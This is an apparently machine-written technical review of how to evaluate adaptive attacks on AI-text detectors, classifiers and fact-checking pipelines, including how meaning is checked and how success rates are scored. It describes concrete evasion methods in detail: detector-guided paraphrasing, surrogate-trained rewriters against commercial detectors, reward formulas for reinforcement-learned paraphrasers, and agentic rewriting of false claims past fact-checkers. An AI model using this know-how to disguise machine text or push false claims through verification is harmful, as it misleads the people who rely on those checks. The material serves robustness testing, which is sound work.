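The simplest automatic check of meaning divides the number of words two texts share by the number of distinct words in the two combined. "My neighbour has diabetes" and "My neighbour has no diabetes" share four of five words, which gives 0.8. "The person next door is diabetic" shares no words with the original and scores 0. A check that requires high overlap would therefore accept the denial and reject the paraphrase. This happens because reversing a sentence usually takes only a word or two, while restating it replaces most of the words. *Similarity Gates Approve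 Reversals* (Frias, 2026) found the same pattern in a set of test sentences, where overlap with the original was about 0.72 for reversals and about 0.06 for faithful full rewrites.

A more common check converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and calculates the cosine of the angle between the two lists. Identical texts score 1. Frias examined such a check in a working system, where a score below 0.60 raises an alarm that a rewritten instruction has changed meaning. One instruction began "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness". Changing "withhold" to "administer" gave a score of 0.96. The check missed all 56 rewrites with changed meanings. A higher threshold would not have fixed this, because those rewrites scored between 0.83 and 1.00, which overlaps with the range for faithful rewrites, 0.87 to 0.99.

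*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives a similar case. Two long sentences about funding had a similarity score of 0.96 when the only difference was that one added the words "very well". Negating one of them raised the score to 0.98. According to *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025), the usual definition of similarity is based mainly on topic and ignores negation.

Some embeddings do distinguish reversals of meaning from paraphrases. When Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that had the same word overlap, the two best of nine configurations separated them with an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.90. But ordinary rewrites vary in word overlap, and the best threshold changed with the overlap. Frias used small sets of sentences and a single annotator, so the results are better evidence that the failure is easy to produce than that it is common or rare.

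An entailment model takes two texts and decides whether the first makes the second definitely true, definitely false or neither. A tester can give it the rewrite first and the original claim second. This suits the one-way rule for false claims, but it works poorly for indirect phrasing. *Entailed Between the Lines* (Havaldar, Alvari and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Sophie, who answers a party invitation with "I am too tired." Readers infer that she would prefer not to go. Havaldar and colleagues trained models on four standard datasets and tested them on explicit and implied facts. The models recognised 91% to 98% of the explicit facts, but three of them recognised only 50% to 53% of the implied facts, and the fourth recognised 71%. A tester who relied on one of the weaker three could discard about half of the valid indirect rewrites.

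Cen and colleagues improved on plain entailment by splitting each claim into its subject, relation, object and details such as dates and negations. An entailment model then checks each part, and fixed rules check dates and quantities. On 400 rewrites labelled by two experts, this method was right 87.5% of the time. The reported rates imply that it accepted 210 rewrites, including 40 that the experts had rejected, and that it rejected 10 valid ones.

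### Language-model judges compared with people

A tester can also ask a language model whether a rewrite is valid. The model can apply any criterion that fits in a prompt, including whether a reader could infer a private fact. *BodhiPromptShield* (Ma, Wu and Yan, 2026), a study of tools that hide personal details before a text reaches an AI agent, compared language models with people on that question. Raters saw the text after details were hidden and one sensitive fact, but not the original text. They judged whether a reader would still learn the fact or confidently infer it.

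The comparison used 102 items, 17 for each of six conditions. The first annotator, one of the authors, did not know which method had produced a text or what any judge had answered. A second person, who was not an author, rated all 102 without seeing the earlier answers. Ma and colleagues report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed share of matching answers and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. The judge from their main experiment matched the first annotator on 58.8% of items. It labeled 81.4% of items "inferable" and the annotator labeled 57.8% that way, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.814 × 0.578 + 0.186 × 0.422, or about 54.9%. Kappa is therefore only about 0.09.

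| Compared with the first annotator | Kappa | Facts called inferable |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with 8 billion parameters | 0.223 | 14.7% |
| Judge with 27 billion (main experiment) | 0.087 | 81.4% |
| Judge with 33 billion | 0.137 | 86.3% |
| Judge with 71 billion | 0.491 | 37.3% |
| Second person | 0.739 | 56.9% |

A word-overlap measure reached 0.250, better than three of the four judges. The judges also erred in different directions. The smallest called 15 of the 102 facts inferable and the 33-billion-parameter judge called 88 inferable, so they disagreed on at least 73. In an evasion test, the smallest judge would reject many valid rewrites, while the two middle-sized ones would accept many that had lost the fact.

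All four judges are open models much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so a current leading model might perform differently. Still, these figures show that a judge's answers can look plausible and be wrong. The main judge and the word-overlap measure suggested that the tools left most facts inferable, but the first annotator found that the share of inferable facts fell from 100% to between 24% and 53%.

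Results on other tasks vary. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), judges agreed with the combined labels of five experts at a kappa of 0.77 to 0.84, within the range of agreement between the experts. The paraphrase judge in *SPARTA* (2025) was less reliable and accepted too many bad paraphrases. It gave the top score in most of its errors, so requiring that score would not have removed them.

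Another option is to keep a rewrite only if several judges accept it, as *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) does in its stricter filter. This removes mistakes that only one judge makes, but not mistakes they all share. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three judges rating how comprehensive a legal analysis was agreed with one another more than three people did, yet each judge's scores correlated only weakly with the human average. The people agreed so little that their average is an unreliable standard too.

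*LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) mentions the Alternative Annotator Test, a useful standard for deciding when a model judge can replace a person. The test checks whether the model agrees with a group of annotators at least as well as a member left out of the group does.

### What human raters have found

In an early study, Morris and colleagues tested two programs that swap synonyms. Ten people rated each altered text from 1 to 5 on whether it preserved the original meaning. The programs averaged 3.28 and 2.70, below the minimum of 4 that Morris and colleagues proposed. They warn against asking whether two texts are "similar", because people tend to say yes when most of the words match.

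They then used human ratings to set stricter similarity thresholds, added a grammar checker and reran one of the programs. Its success rate on three sets of reviews fell from 85–93% to 5–14%. The drop shows how much loose checking had inflated the earlier figures, but only for synonym swaps. The new threshold for whole passages was a cosine similarity of 0.98, and some of Frias's examples with changed meanings scored above that, although with a different embedding model.

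Language models preserve meaning better than those programs did, at least by looser standards. For *Beyond Global Scalars* (2026), three annotators checked 300 rewrites from a test of AI-text detectors and judged at least 92% of them fluent and faithful to the topic. Staying on topic may be enough when rewriting an AI-written essay, but a rewrite can stay on topic and still turn a false claim into a true one.

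*Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) compared people with a language model at rewriting statements to mislead an automated lie detector. A separate group of 349 people rated whether each text followed realistically from a three-sentence summary of the original. They also rated unaltered originals as a baseline. The model's rewrites were rated as highly as the originals, but the human ones were rated lower, and the researchers excluded the 70 lowest-rated of 293. A short summary leaves out most details, so this method can miss a rewrite that changes one.

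### Sixty evasions, of which annotators reject 24

Suppose a classifier flags 100 target texts, a tester rewrites each one once, and 60 of the rewrites evade detection. Annotators then reject 24 of the 60 because the original label no longer applies to them, which leaves 36 valid evasions.

| Calculation | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 60 / 100 | 60% | How often the rewritten text gets through, valid or not |
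| 36 / 100 | 36% | How often the rewriter turns a target text into a valid evasion |
| 36 / 76 | 47% | A mixture, since nobody checked the 40 rewrites that the classifier caught |

The valid success rate is 36%. Removing the 24 rejected texts from the denominator raises it to 47%, although the rewriter has done no better. To measure how often the classifier misses a valid rewrite, annotators must also check the 40 rewrites it caught. If they reject 10 of those, 66 valid rewrites remain, of which the classifier missed 36, or 55%. This is a fair measure of the classifier, but it doesn't show how often the rewriter fails to produce a usable text. A rewriter that produced one valid text in 100 attempts would score 100% if the classifier missed that text.

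In Cen and colleagues' experiments, one model rewrote 375 false claims by dropping or weakening details. Of these rewrites, 294 fooled a verifier, a raw rate of 78.4%, but only one of the 294 passed the validity check, a valid rate of 0.27%. Another model using the same approach had a raw rate of 41.1% and a valid rate of 2.1%. An embedding filter would have lowered the second model's raw rate only to 40.3%.

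Checking validity can also change which attacker looks stronger. Against a second verifier, the check cut the success rate of one model's more complex rewrites from 90.0% of claims to 15.1%, but cut the other model's rate only from 57.1% to 51.7%.

Pfründer and colleagues removed the 70 rejected human rewrites from their analysis. About 52% of the remaining 223 misled the lie detector. Counting the 70 as failures would lower the rate to about 40%.

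The 36% in the example applies to a rewriter that makes one attempt per text. When the check rejects an evasion, a valid one may still exist. Cen and colleagues asked a language model to repair 40 invalid evasions with as few changes as possible. All 40 then passed the validity check, and nine still fooled the verifier. An attacker can also apply the meaning check while searching for evasions or training its paraphraser, instead of losing successes to the check afterwards.

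### Sampling, blind annotation and disagreement

The valid success rate equals the raw rate times the share of evasions that are valid (60% × 36/60 = 36%), so annotators can estimate that share from a random sample if there are too many evasions to read. The following procedure draws on the studies above.

1. Turn the rule behind the labels into one question, and write it down before looking at any results. Ask about fluency separately. In *Say It Another Way* (2025), one annotator rejected a clumsy paraphrase as unrealistic and another accepted it, though they may have agreed about its meaning.
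2. Sample evasions from each rewriter separately, and calculate a valid rate for each. Cen and colleagues drew 40 rewrites from every combination of model and rewriting method.
3. Mix in some rewrites that the classifier caught, some unaltered originals and some obvious failures, such as negations. The originals show how often annotators reject valid text, and the obvious failures reveal anyone who is not reading carefully.
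4. Hide the name of the rewriter, the classifier's decision and any judge's answer. For private facts, hide the original text as well, because someone who has read it already knows the fact.
5. Have at least two people answer independently for every item, and calculate their agreement before they discuss anything.
6. Let a third person decide the disputed items, and keep the first answers.

Suppose that two annotators in the example both accepted 33 of the 60 evasions, both rejected 21 and disagreed on six. A third person accepted three of the six, which gives the total of 36 accepted evasions. The tester should also report the range from 33% to 39%, which covers every way of settling the disputed cases.

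A judge can label the remaining evasions once the tester has measured its error rates on the annotated sample. In Cen and colleagues' study, 81% of the rewrites that the automatic check accepted were valid, as were about 5% of those it rejected. If the same check accepted 600 of 1,000 new rewrites, the tester would estimate that 0.81 × 600 + 0.05 × 400, or about 506, were valid. This estimate holds only if the new rewrites resemble those in the sample, so the tester needs to annotate another sample when the rewriter changes.

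## Running an attacker that learns from the detector

An adaptive attacker can check that each rewrite is valid before querying the detector. Published attacks on text detectors produce rewrites in different ways and get different information from the detector, but most follow the same loop.

### The attack loop

1. Write one or more new versions of the text.
2. Discard any version that fails the validity check.
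3. Submit the rest to the detector.
4. If a version reaches the goal, usually a score below the threshold, stop and record a success.
5. Otherwise, use the detector's response to decide what to change, and return to step 1. When the query budget runs out, record a failure.

In *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026) ran this loop against fact-checking systems that return only "true" or "false". One instance of the language model GPT-4o rewrote a claim, and a second used the outcome to revise the first one's instructions. The attacker had ten attempts per claim. Each rewrite had to pass four checks: an embedding similarity of at least 0.61, a BERTScore of at least 0.77, and two yes-or-no judgements by language models, one on meaning and one on fluency. BERTScore matches the words of two texts by comparing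 their embeddings in context. In one example, the first rewrite was too far from the original, the second passed the checks but did not fool the system, and the third succeeded.

Testers need to state what counts against the budget. In *DecisionRobust* (2026), a paraphrase that fails the validity check still uses up an attempt. If the attacker could replace such paraphrases without using another attempt, the success rate would rise even though the detector was no weaker.

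The loop can run separately for each text, or it can run in advance on thousands of practice texts to train a model that later rewrites any text in one attempt.

### Decisions, scores and gradients

An attacker who sees scores, not just decisions, can continue from the failed rewrite that came closest to the threshold. An attacker with access to the model itself can also calculate gradients, which show how a small change to each part of the input would move the score. One gradient calculation covers the whole text, whereas an attacker with only scores has to try changes one by one.

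*HQA-Attack* (2024) calls attacks "hard-label" if they use only the classifier's decisions and "soft-label" if they use its scores. Hard-label attacks that swap words usually start with a text so heavily altered that the classifier gets it wrong, then restore as many original words as they can while it stays wrong. Decisions are enough for this because the attack only has to check whether the classifier is still wrong after each word is restored.

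The detector's yes-or-no decisions work less well for training a rewriter. Some training methods reward a rewrite for doing better than other rewrites of the same text. If the detector flags all of them, a reward based on its decisions is the same for each, and the model learns nothing about evasion from that text, whereas scores would still rank the rewrites.

An attacker who sees only the detector's decisions can train a surrogate, which is a second detector that imitates the first. The attacker submits a few thousand texts to the original detector, trains the surrogate on the decisions, and then uses the surrogate's scores and gradients to find rewrites that evade it. The attack works if those rewrites also evade the original detector.

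### Word-substitution search

The early attacks replaced individual words. TextFooler, a well-known example, uses the classifier's scores to find the words that matter most and the best replacements for them. Meng, Fan and colleagues (2025) found in *GradEscape* that TextFooler needed 500 to 700 queries per text against detectors of AI-written text.

Other programs use a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of altered texts and combines the most successful ones. *TextHacker* (2022) reports that such an attack had a low success rate on film reviews with up to 2,000 queries per text, but that the rate rose quickly with a larger budget. A more recent genetic search, in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026), reduced accuracy more than two earlier programs did, but it needed more queries than either and changed almost twice as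 many words. Morris and colleagues showed that a search allowed to change more words can also produce more rewrites with the wrong meaning.

### Guiding a paraphraser word by word

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Cheng, Sadasivan and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Paraphrasing*, let a detector influence each of these choices. At every step, a paraphraser with 8 billion parameters proposes up to 50 likely next tokens. The program adds each one to the text written so far, scores the results with a detector, and keeps the token that gives the lowest score. If *y* is the text so far, *C* the set of candidates and *D* the detector's score, the chosen token is

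$$t^{*}=\arg\min_{t\in C}\ D(y\oplus t)$$

where ⊕ means adding the token to the end. The method requires no training. The only protection for the meaning is that the paraphraser has to find a token likely before the detector can choose it. A paraphrase of 300 tokens can take up to 15,000 scores, so the attacker needs a detector that runs on their own computer. This guiding detector doesn't have to be the one under test.

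Cheng and colleagues took 2,000 AI-written and 2,000 human texts from MAGE, a collection drawn from many sources. MAGE is also the name of a detector trained on that collection. To test two watermark detectors, KGW and Unigram, they generated watermarked texts from the openings of the AI-written texts. The table gives each detector's TPR at 1% FPR. RoBERTa-Large, an OpenAI classifier, guided the attack in the last column, and the bottom row is the plain average of the eight detectors.

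| Detector | No attack | Simple paraphrase | Three rounds of paraphrasing | Guided paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large | 16.3% | 9.6% | 5.9% | 0.0% |
| RoBERTa-Base | 18.2% | 11.9% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| MAGE | 76.8% | 61.6% | 58.5% | 14.2% |
| RADAR | 12.4% | 14.0% | 11.7% | 4.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 32.3% | 32.6% | 27.6% | 0.3% |
| GLTR | 17.4% | 4.9% | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| KGW watermark | 100.0% | 29.5% | 15.5% | 13.1% |
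| Unigram watermark | 99.9% | 60.9% | 42.4% | 29.4% |
| Average | 46.7% | 28.1% | 21.5% | 7.7% |

Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC rose from 0.666 to 0.873 under simple paraphrasing, as it did for five of the nine detectors that Shill and Nandi tested with DIPPER. But when the paraphraser was guided away from wording that a detector recognises, Fast-DetectGPT caught almost nothing. A test with only simple paraphrases would have suggested that rewording does not weaken the detector.

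The gap between guided and simple paraphrasing is more informative for some detectors than for others. Five of the eight caught less than a third of the texts before any attack, so their detection rates had little room to fall. On the KGW watermark, three rounds of ordinary paraphrasing worked nearly as well as guided paraphrasing, probably because any thorough rewording removes that watermark and RoBERTa-Large was not trained to recognise it.

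Guided paraphrasing reduced quality less than repeated paraphrasing did. GPT-4o rated the simple paraphrases 4.75 out of 5, the guided ones 4.48 and those from three rounds 4.26. These ratings come from a single model, and a high rating does not guarantee that a paraphrase kept every detail.

### Passing gradients to the rewriter

Gradients from a detector cannot normally reach a paraphraser, because the paraphraser has to settle on a particular word. A slight change in its probabilities usually produces the same word and therefore the same score. Meng and colleagues solved this by skipping the choice during training. A detector's first step is to convert each token into an embedding. They gave the detector an average of all the embeddings in its vocabulary, weighted by the paraphraser's probabilities:

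$$e_i=\sum_{v}p_i(v)\,w_v$$

Here *p*ᵢ(*v*) is the probability of token *v* at position *i*, and *w*ᵥ is that token's embedding. If the paraphraser gives "large" a probability of 0.7 and "big" 0.3, the detector receives a mixture of their embeddings in those proportions. The gradient shows whether shifting probability towards "big" would make the text look more human.

Training minimises a weighted sum of three penalties:

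$$\mathcal{L}=\alpha L_{\text{wording}}+\beta L_{\text{meaning}}+(1-\alpha-\beta)L_{\text{detector}}$$

The first penalty grows as the rewrite departs from the original tokens, the second as the rewrite's embedding moves away from the original's, and the third as the detector becomes more confident that a machine wrote the rewrite. Higher values of α and β produce milder rewrites. The rewriter has 139 million parameters, compared with 11 billion for DIPPER. With word overlap held at about 90%, it evaded detection more often than four other programs did on all four text collections.

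Meng and colleagues also attacked two commercial detectors, Sapling and Scribbr, without access to the models. They trained a surrogate on each detector's decisions about 2,000 texts and then trained a rewriter against the surrogate. The percentages are the share of AI-written texts that each detector missed.

| Detector | Text collection | Missed before | Missed after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sapling | HC3 (answers to questions) | 0.0% | 44.8% |
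| Sapling | GPTWiki (encyclopaedia introductions) | 2.6% | 57.8% |
| Scribbr | HC3 | 1.8% | 78.5% |
| Scribbr | GPA (academic writing) | 0.8% | 65.8% |

The 2,000 queries to Sapling cost about $10. Scribbr has since introduced stronger detectors, so the Scribbr results apply to an older version. The rewrites read worse than the originals. On the HC3 texts rewritten for Sapling, an automatic measure of writing quality fell from 0.80 to 0.69.

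The attacker makes 2,000 queries during training and none afterwards, so a query budget per text does not describe this attack well. TextFooler, which makes 500 to 700 queries per text, would pass that total within five texts. Testers should therefore report training queries separately from queries for each new text.

### Learning from rewards

*StealthRL* trains a paraphraser by reinforcement learning, which needs scores but no gradients from the detector. The paraphraser is a language model with 4 billion parameters. For each practice text, training has four steps:

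1. The model writes eight paraphrases.
2. Two detectors and an embedding model score each one, and the program combines the scores into a reward.
3. The program compares each reward with the average of the eight.
4. An update makes the better paraphrases more likely and the worse ones less likely, with a penalty if the model drifts far from its original behaviour.

Before a step that puts the detector scores on a common scale, the reward is

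$$R=1-(0.6\,p_{\text{RoBERTa}}+0.4\,p_{\text{Fast-DetectGPT}})+0.1\,\text{sim}(x,y)$$

where each *p* is a detector's estimate that a machine wrote the paraphrase, and sim is the embedding similarity between the original *x* and the paraphrase *y*. Three passes over 10,000 texts, with eight paraphrases each, come to 240,000 paraphrases. All the adaptation happens here. Afterwards, the model writes one paraphrase per text and never consults a detector.

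The test ran four detectors, two of which were not used in training, on 14,656 AI-written texts from MAGE. The table shows the TPR at 1% FPR.

| Detector | Used in training | No attack | Simple paraphrase | Best of four | StealthRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large | Yes | 20.3% | 11.1% | 5.8% | 0.2% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Yes | 38.8% | 14.8% | 9.2% | 0.2% |
| Binoculars | No | 36.7% | 15.8% | 5.1% | 0.2% |
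| MAGE | No | 84.3% | 72.0% | 66.6% | 8.9% |
| Mean | | 45.0% | 28.4% | 21.7% | 2.4% |

The mean TPR of 0.024 is far below the 0.284 for simple paraphrasing. The "best of four" column is meant to represent Cheng and colleagues' method but uses a much weaker version. It generates four complete paraphrases and normally keeps the one with the lowest RoBERTa score among those similar enough to the original. Cheng and colleagues compared up to 50 options for each token, and in their own test RoBERTa guidance cut MAGE's detection rate to 14.2%. So the table does not show that reinforcement learning beats guided paraphrasing.

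StealthRL's rewrites often lost the original meaning. An entailment model estimated the probability that the original implied the rewrite, and vice versa. The lower of the two probabilities averaged 0.316, compared with 0.967 for simple paraphrases. A language-model judge rated the rewrites' similarity to the originals at 2.64 out of 5, compared with 4.06 for the simple paraphrases. But embedding similarity, the only part of the reward for preserving meaning, was still 0.901, so it barely reflected the loss. The reported attack success rate of 97.6% includes many evasions that would probably fail a human check.

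### Setting a limit on lost meaning

A fixed weight such as 0.1 doesn't tell the tester how much meaning the attacker will give up. *Detector-Evasive LLM Paraphrasing via Constrained Policy Optimization* instead makes evasion the goal and sets a minimum for meaning. Its method, DEPO, chooses the paraphraser's parameters θ to solve

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\,[1-p(y)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}\,[B(x,y)]\ge 0.85$$

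Here *p*(*y*) is the detector's estimate that a machine wrote the paraphrase, *B* is the BERTScore between the original and the paraphrase, and 𝔼 averages over texts. As in StealthRL, another term keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

DEPO enforces the minimum with a weight λ on meaning that changes during training:

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\max\big(0,\ \lambda_t-\eta\,(\bar{B}_t-0.85)\big)$$

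If the average BERTScore of the latest paraphrases, *B̄*ₜ, falls below 0.85, the weight rises and training puts more emphasis on meaning. If the average is above 0.85, the weight falls and training puts more emphasis on evasion. The constant η sets how fast the weight changes.

The results below are for attacks trained and tested against the MAGE detector. Evasion is the share of AI-written texts that the detector missed, reported first at its default threshold of 0.5 and then at the stricter threshold for a 1% false positive rate.

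| Method | Average BERTScore | Evasion at 0.5 | Evasion at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple paraphrase | 0.854 | 3.0% | 27.6% |
| Evasion only | 0.798 | 89.5% | 99.5% |
| Fixed weight of 0.1 on meaning | 0.805 | 91.3% | 99.4% |
| Fixed weight of 0.3 | 0.834 | 76.8% | 95.3% |
| Fixed weight of 0.5 | 0.837 | 34.7% | 66.8% |
| DEPO | 0.857 | 72.5% | 95.7% |

None of the three fixed weights reached the minimum. Raising the weight from 0.3 to 0.5 cut evasion by more than half at the default threshold but hardly improved the BERTScore. DEPO met the minimum and still evaded detection on 72.5% of texts.

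The result depends heavily on the minimum the tester sets. The average value of 1 − *p*(*y*) was 0.867 with a minimum of 0.80, 0.707 with 0.85, and 0.019 with 0.90, where the attack had almost no effect. A tester who reported only the result at 0.90 could call the detector robust.

Some rewrites can be invalid even when the attack meets the minimum, because the minimum applies to the average and individual rewrites can fall well below it. BERTScore also misses some reversals of meaning. Swapping the names in "Alicia gave Marcus the camera before the concert" produces a sentence that scores 0.917 against the original, above the 0.85 minimum. The 72.5% is therefore a raw success rate, although DEPO preserves meaning much better than StealthRL, whose rewrites averaged 0.613 in the same comparison.

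### Learning from earlier attempts or simply trying again

An attacker who makes ten attempts will succeed more often than one who makes a single attempt, even without learning anything. To measure the value of feedback, a tester has to give the adaptive attacker and the fixed attacker the same number of attempts.

Bethany and colleagues ran three versions of an attacker against four fact-checking pipelines, using 500 political claims. Three of the pipelines, ICL, Verifact and Perplexity, search the web and use a language model to judge the evidence. The fourth, ClaimBuster, is an older system that looks for matching words. Each version of the attacker had up to ten attempts and stopped at the first success. One kept the same instructions throughout, another revised them based on its latest attempt, and the third revised them based on all its attempts so far.

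| Pipeline | No history | Latest attempt | Full history | Gain from full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICL | 20.1% | 25.0% | 30.4% | 10.2 points |
| Perplexity | 14.6% | 18.1% | 20.0% | 5.4 points |
| Verifact | 35.9% | 39.6% | 40.3% | 4.4 points |
| ClaimBuster | 95.0% | 93.1% | 97.0% | 2.0 points |

These rates appear to be shares of the claims that each pipeline judged correctly before the attack, and they cannot be shares of all 500 claims. Perplexity had judged 431 claims correctly, and one comparison program scored 0.23% on it, which is one claim in 431. Most of the other rates also fit the number of claims their pipeline had judged correctly.

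Most of the success came from repeated rewriting. The attacker without any history succeeded about two-thirds as often as the one with full history on ICL, and almost nine-tenths as often on Verifact. If the runs are treated as independent samples, the gain from full history is much larger than chance would explain on ICL and slightly larger on Perplexity, but on Verifact it could be chance. On ClaimBuster, the attacker that saw only its latest attempt did worse than the one that saw none, although Bethany and colleagues say that more history consistently helped.

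The history also included the results of the validity checks, so part of the gain may come from learning to write acceptable rewrites rather than from learning about the pipeline. Separating these effects would require testing a version of the attacker that sees only the validity results.

Some successful attacks may not be valid. Successful rewrites often contained words such as "might", "reportedly" and "potentially", which can weaken a false claim until it is no longer false. People rated 200 practice pairs to help set the similarity thresholds, but nobody reviewed the successful attacks.

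*DecisionRobust* includes two useful controls for any adaptive test. One submits each unchanged text eight times to measure how often the classifier's answer changes at random. The other makes four independent paraphrases without feedback. An adaptive attacker should beat each control when given the same number of attempts.

### Transfer between AI-text detectors

An attacker can practise on one detector and evade another if the adversarial examples transfer between them. Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020) made the first systematic study of this transfer for text classifiers in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*. They found that attacking certain groups of models together produced examples that fooled almost every other model they tried.

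Rewrites also transfer between many detectors of AI-written text. Cheng and colleagues used four detectors as guides and measured the effect on eight. Depending on the guide, the eight detectors' TPR at 1% FPR fell by an average of 81% to 88% of its original value. They attribute this to good detectors all learning roughly the same picture of human writing, so that when one classifies a text as human, the others do too. StealthRL's results on Binoculars and MAGE are consistent with this.

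DEPO's results show that the choice of training detector still matters. On texts from RAID, a paraphraser trained against MAGE evaded MAGE on 86% of texts and RADAR on 65%. One trained against RADAR evaded RADAR on 95% but MAGE on only 19%. The two paraphrasers also learned from different text collections, which may explain part of the difference.

Rewriting text to evade one detector can even make it easier for another to catch. In the same study, RADAR missed 28% of unaltered MAGE texts but only 1% of the versions StealthRL rewrote. But the DEPO paraphraser trained directly against RADAR evaded it on almost every RAID text, so the StealthRL result alone does not show that RADAR resists adaptive attacks.

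An attack can transfer to an unseen detector without making the text more human. *Team DArgk at the 2026 ELOQUENT lab* (2026) describes an entry to a competition to evade detectors that participants could not see. The team trained a language model against a surrogate detector from an earlier round and found that high evasion could come from simpler language rather than more elaborate, human-like writing.

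### Saving adaptive rewrites for later tests

StealthRL's trained paraphraser needs no queries, so a tester can run it once, save its output and try any number of detectors on the same texts. This is a static test for Binoculars and MAGE, which played no part in training, but not for RoBERTa-Large and Fast-DetectGPT, whose scores were used to train the paraphraser. *Robust Text Classification* (2023) uses "static" similarly, for altered texts made by attacking other models and then reused.

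*MGTEVAL* (2026), a platform for testing detectors, stores each altered text with the identity of its original and the type of attack. For adaptive rewrites, the records should also list the detectors that supplied feedback, their versions and the number of queries. Without this information, nobody can tell later whether a detector being tested was already used to produce the texts.

Saved adaptive rewrites are harder to detect than ordinary paraphrases, but they can quickly become a poor measure of a detector once developers train it on them. Meng and colleagues added 200 rewrites from one trained rewriter to a detector's training data, and that rewriter's evasion rate on news articles fell to 11.0%. A second rewriter, trained by the same method but with different random choices, evaded the retrained detector on 71.2% of texts. Testing only on the first rewriter's saved output would not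 have revealed this weakness.

*StealthRL* reports two further runs with new random seeds, in which the mean TPR at 1% FPR stayed between 2.4% and 2.5%. Both runs used the same trained paraphraser, so they show that its output is stable, but not how a newly trained paraphraser would perform. Testing that would require repeating the training as well as the rewriting.

### When a failed attack says little about the detector

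A detector can pass an adaptive test because the attacker was poor, often because the query limit did not suit the attack method. Bethany and colleagues allowed TextFooler and three other word-changing programs ten queries each, and none succeeded on more than 3.9% of claims against the three modern pipelines. In Meng and colleagues' tests, TextFooler had needed 500 to 700 queries per text. The programs also had to attack a surrogate because the pipelines did not return the scores that the programs require. Their low success rates are therefore weak evidence of how well the pipelines resist word changes.

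Plotting success against the number of queries helps reveal this problem. If the curve is still rising when the budget runs out, a larger budget would probably give a higher success rate. Bethany and colleagues' full-history attacker reached 60% to 75% of its final success rate after four attempts, and they expect attempts beyond the tenth to add less than two percentage points. A flat curve can also mean that the attacker is stuck, so it doesn't prove that no successful rewrite remains.

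The attacker may also be trained on the wrong objective. When the DEPO study tested StealthRL's rewrites against the MAGE detector, only 2.1% evaded it at the default threshold, but 78.9% did at the threshold for a 1% false positive rate. An attacker trained to lower the average score may stall just above the threshold that matters.

AUROC can also mislead when it falls far below 0.5, because the detector can still separate human texts from rewrites if its operator reverses the rule. StealthRL reduced Binoculars' AUROC to 0.055, which means that a random human text scored higher than a random rewrite 94.5% of the time. The DEPO study therefore measures how far AUROC is from 0.5. But an attacker who only wants to stay below the existing threshold has no reason to aim for 0.5. Against RADAR, the paraphraser trained only for evasion produced an AUROC further from 0.5 than DEPO did, yet evaded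 detection on more texts (98.3% against 95.2%).

A search can also fail because of where it starts. Some decision-only attacks need a starting text that has been altered and that the classifier gets wrong, and they cannot proceed until they find one. *LBA* (2026) gives all the decision-only attacks in its comparison the same method for finding a starting text, so that none benefits from a better start. Meng and colleagues faced a related problem when a detector and their usual rewriter divided text into tokens differently. They built a new rewriter from the detector's own type of language model and trained it first to copy text and then to evade detection. The choice of rewriting model also matters. In *EvoHarmBench* (2026), a test of content moderation, the same loop succeeded on 73.0% of samples with one model but on 12.29% with another that refused many requests.

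The best safeguard is to run the attack first on a detector without the defence under test. Suppose 5% of rewrites evade a defended detector. If 80% evade the same detector without the defence, the defence probably lowered the evasion rate, at least against that attack. If only 6% evade it, the attack is too weak to test the defence.

Meng and colleagues' own defence passes this check but still needs a stronger test. They paraphrased all the training texts, trained a new detector on the results, and paraphrased every incoming text before scoring it. On news articles, their attack evaded ordinary detectors almost every time but evaded the new one less than 20% of the time. However, the share of human-written articles flagged rose from 14.8% to 64.3%, so some of the apparent protection came from flagging most texts regardless of their source.

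They also argue that an attacker could not train a gradient-based rewriter against this defence, because the paraphraser and the detector can use different tokens. But an attacker could use reinforcement learning, which does not need gradients to pass through the paraphraser, by submitting rewrites to the whole system and training on the final scores. A convincing test of the defence would have to include that attacker.

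## Scoring the tests and choosing sample sizes

The success rate of an attack depends on the detector, but also on which texts the tester counts and how many attempts the attacker gets. Readers cannot compare one rate with another unless they know these details. A report on a test should therefore give:

- the threshold, how the tester set it, and confirmation that it stayed fixed
- the share of target texts the detector catches before any rewriting
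- the share of harmless texts it flags, including rewritten ones if honest writers make similar changes
- the number of valid evasions, and the number of texts the attacker tried
- what the attacker could see, and the query budget for each text, with any training queries listed separately
- the cost in money or computing time

### Which texts belong in the denominator

The invented classifier flags 140 of 200 target texts and misses 60. If an attacker finds valid evasions for 35 of the 140, the success rate among texts the classifier first caught is 25%, which measures what the attack adds. The attacker can also submit the other 60 texts unchanged, so 95 of the 200 get through, and this 47.5% rate measures how exposed the operator is.

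In a static test, the tester has to score all 200 rewrites instead of adding the 60 missed texts to the successes. A fixed rewriter changes every text, including those the classifier had already missed, and the classifier may catch some of them after the rewrite.

Counting only the texts a detector initially caught can also make a poor detector look good. Suppose a second detector catches only the 40 most obvious of the 200 texts, and the attacker gets four of them past it. The attacker's success rate is 10%, which looks better than the first detector's 25%, but 164 texts get through. A fair comparison of two detectors uses either all the texts or only those that both initially caught.

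Papers do not always state the denominator of the success rates they report. *LBA* used 500 film reviews to attack a classifier built on BERT, but its success rates fit a denominator of 482, presumably the number of reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly.

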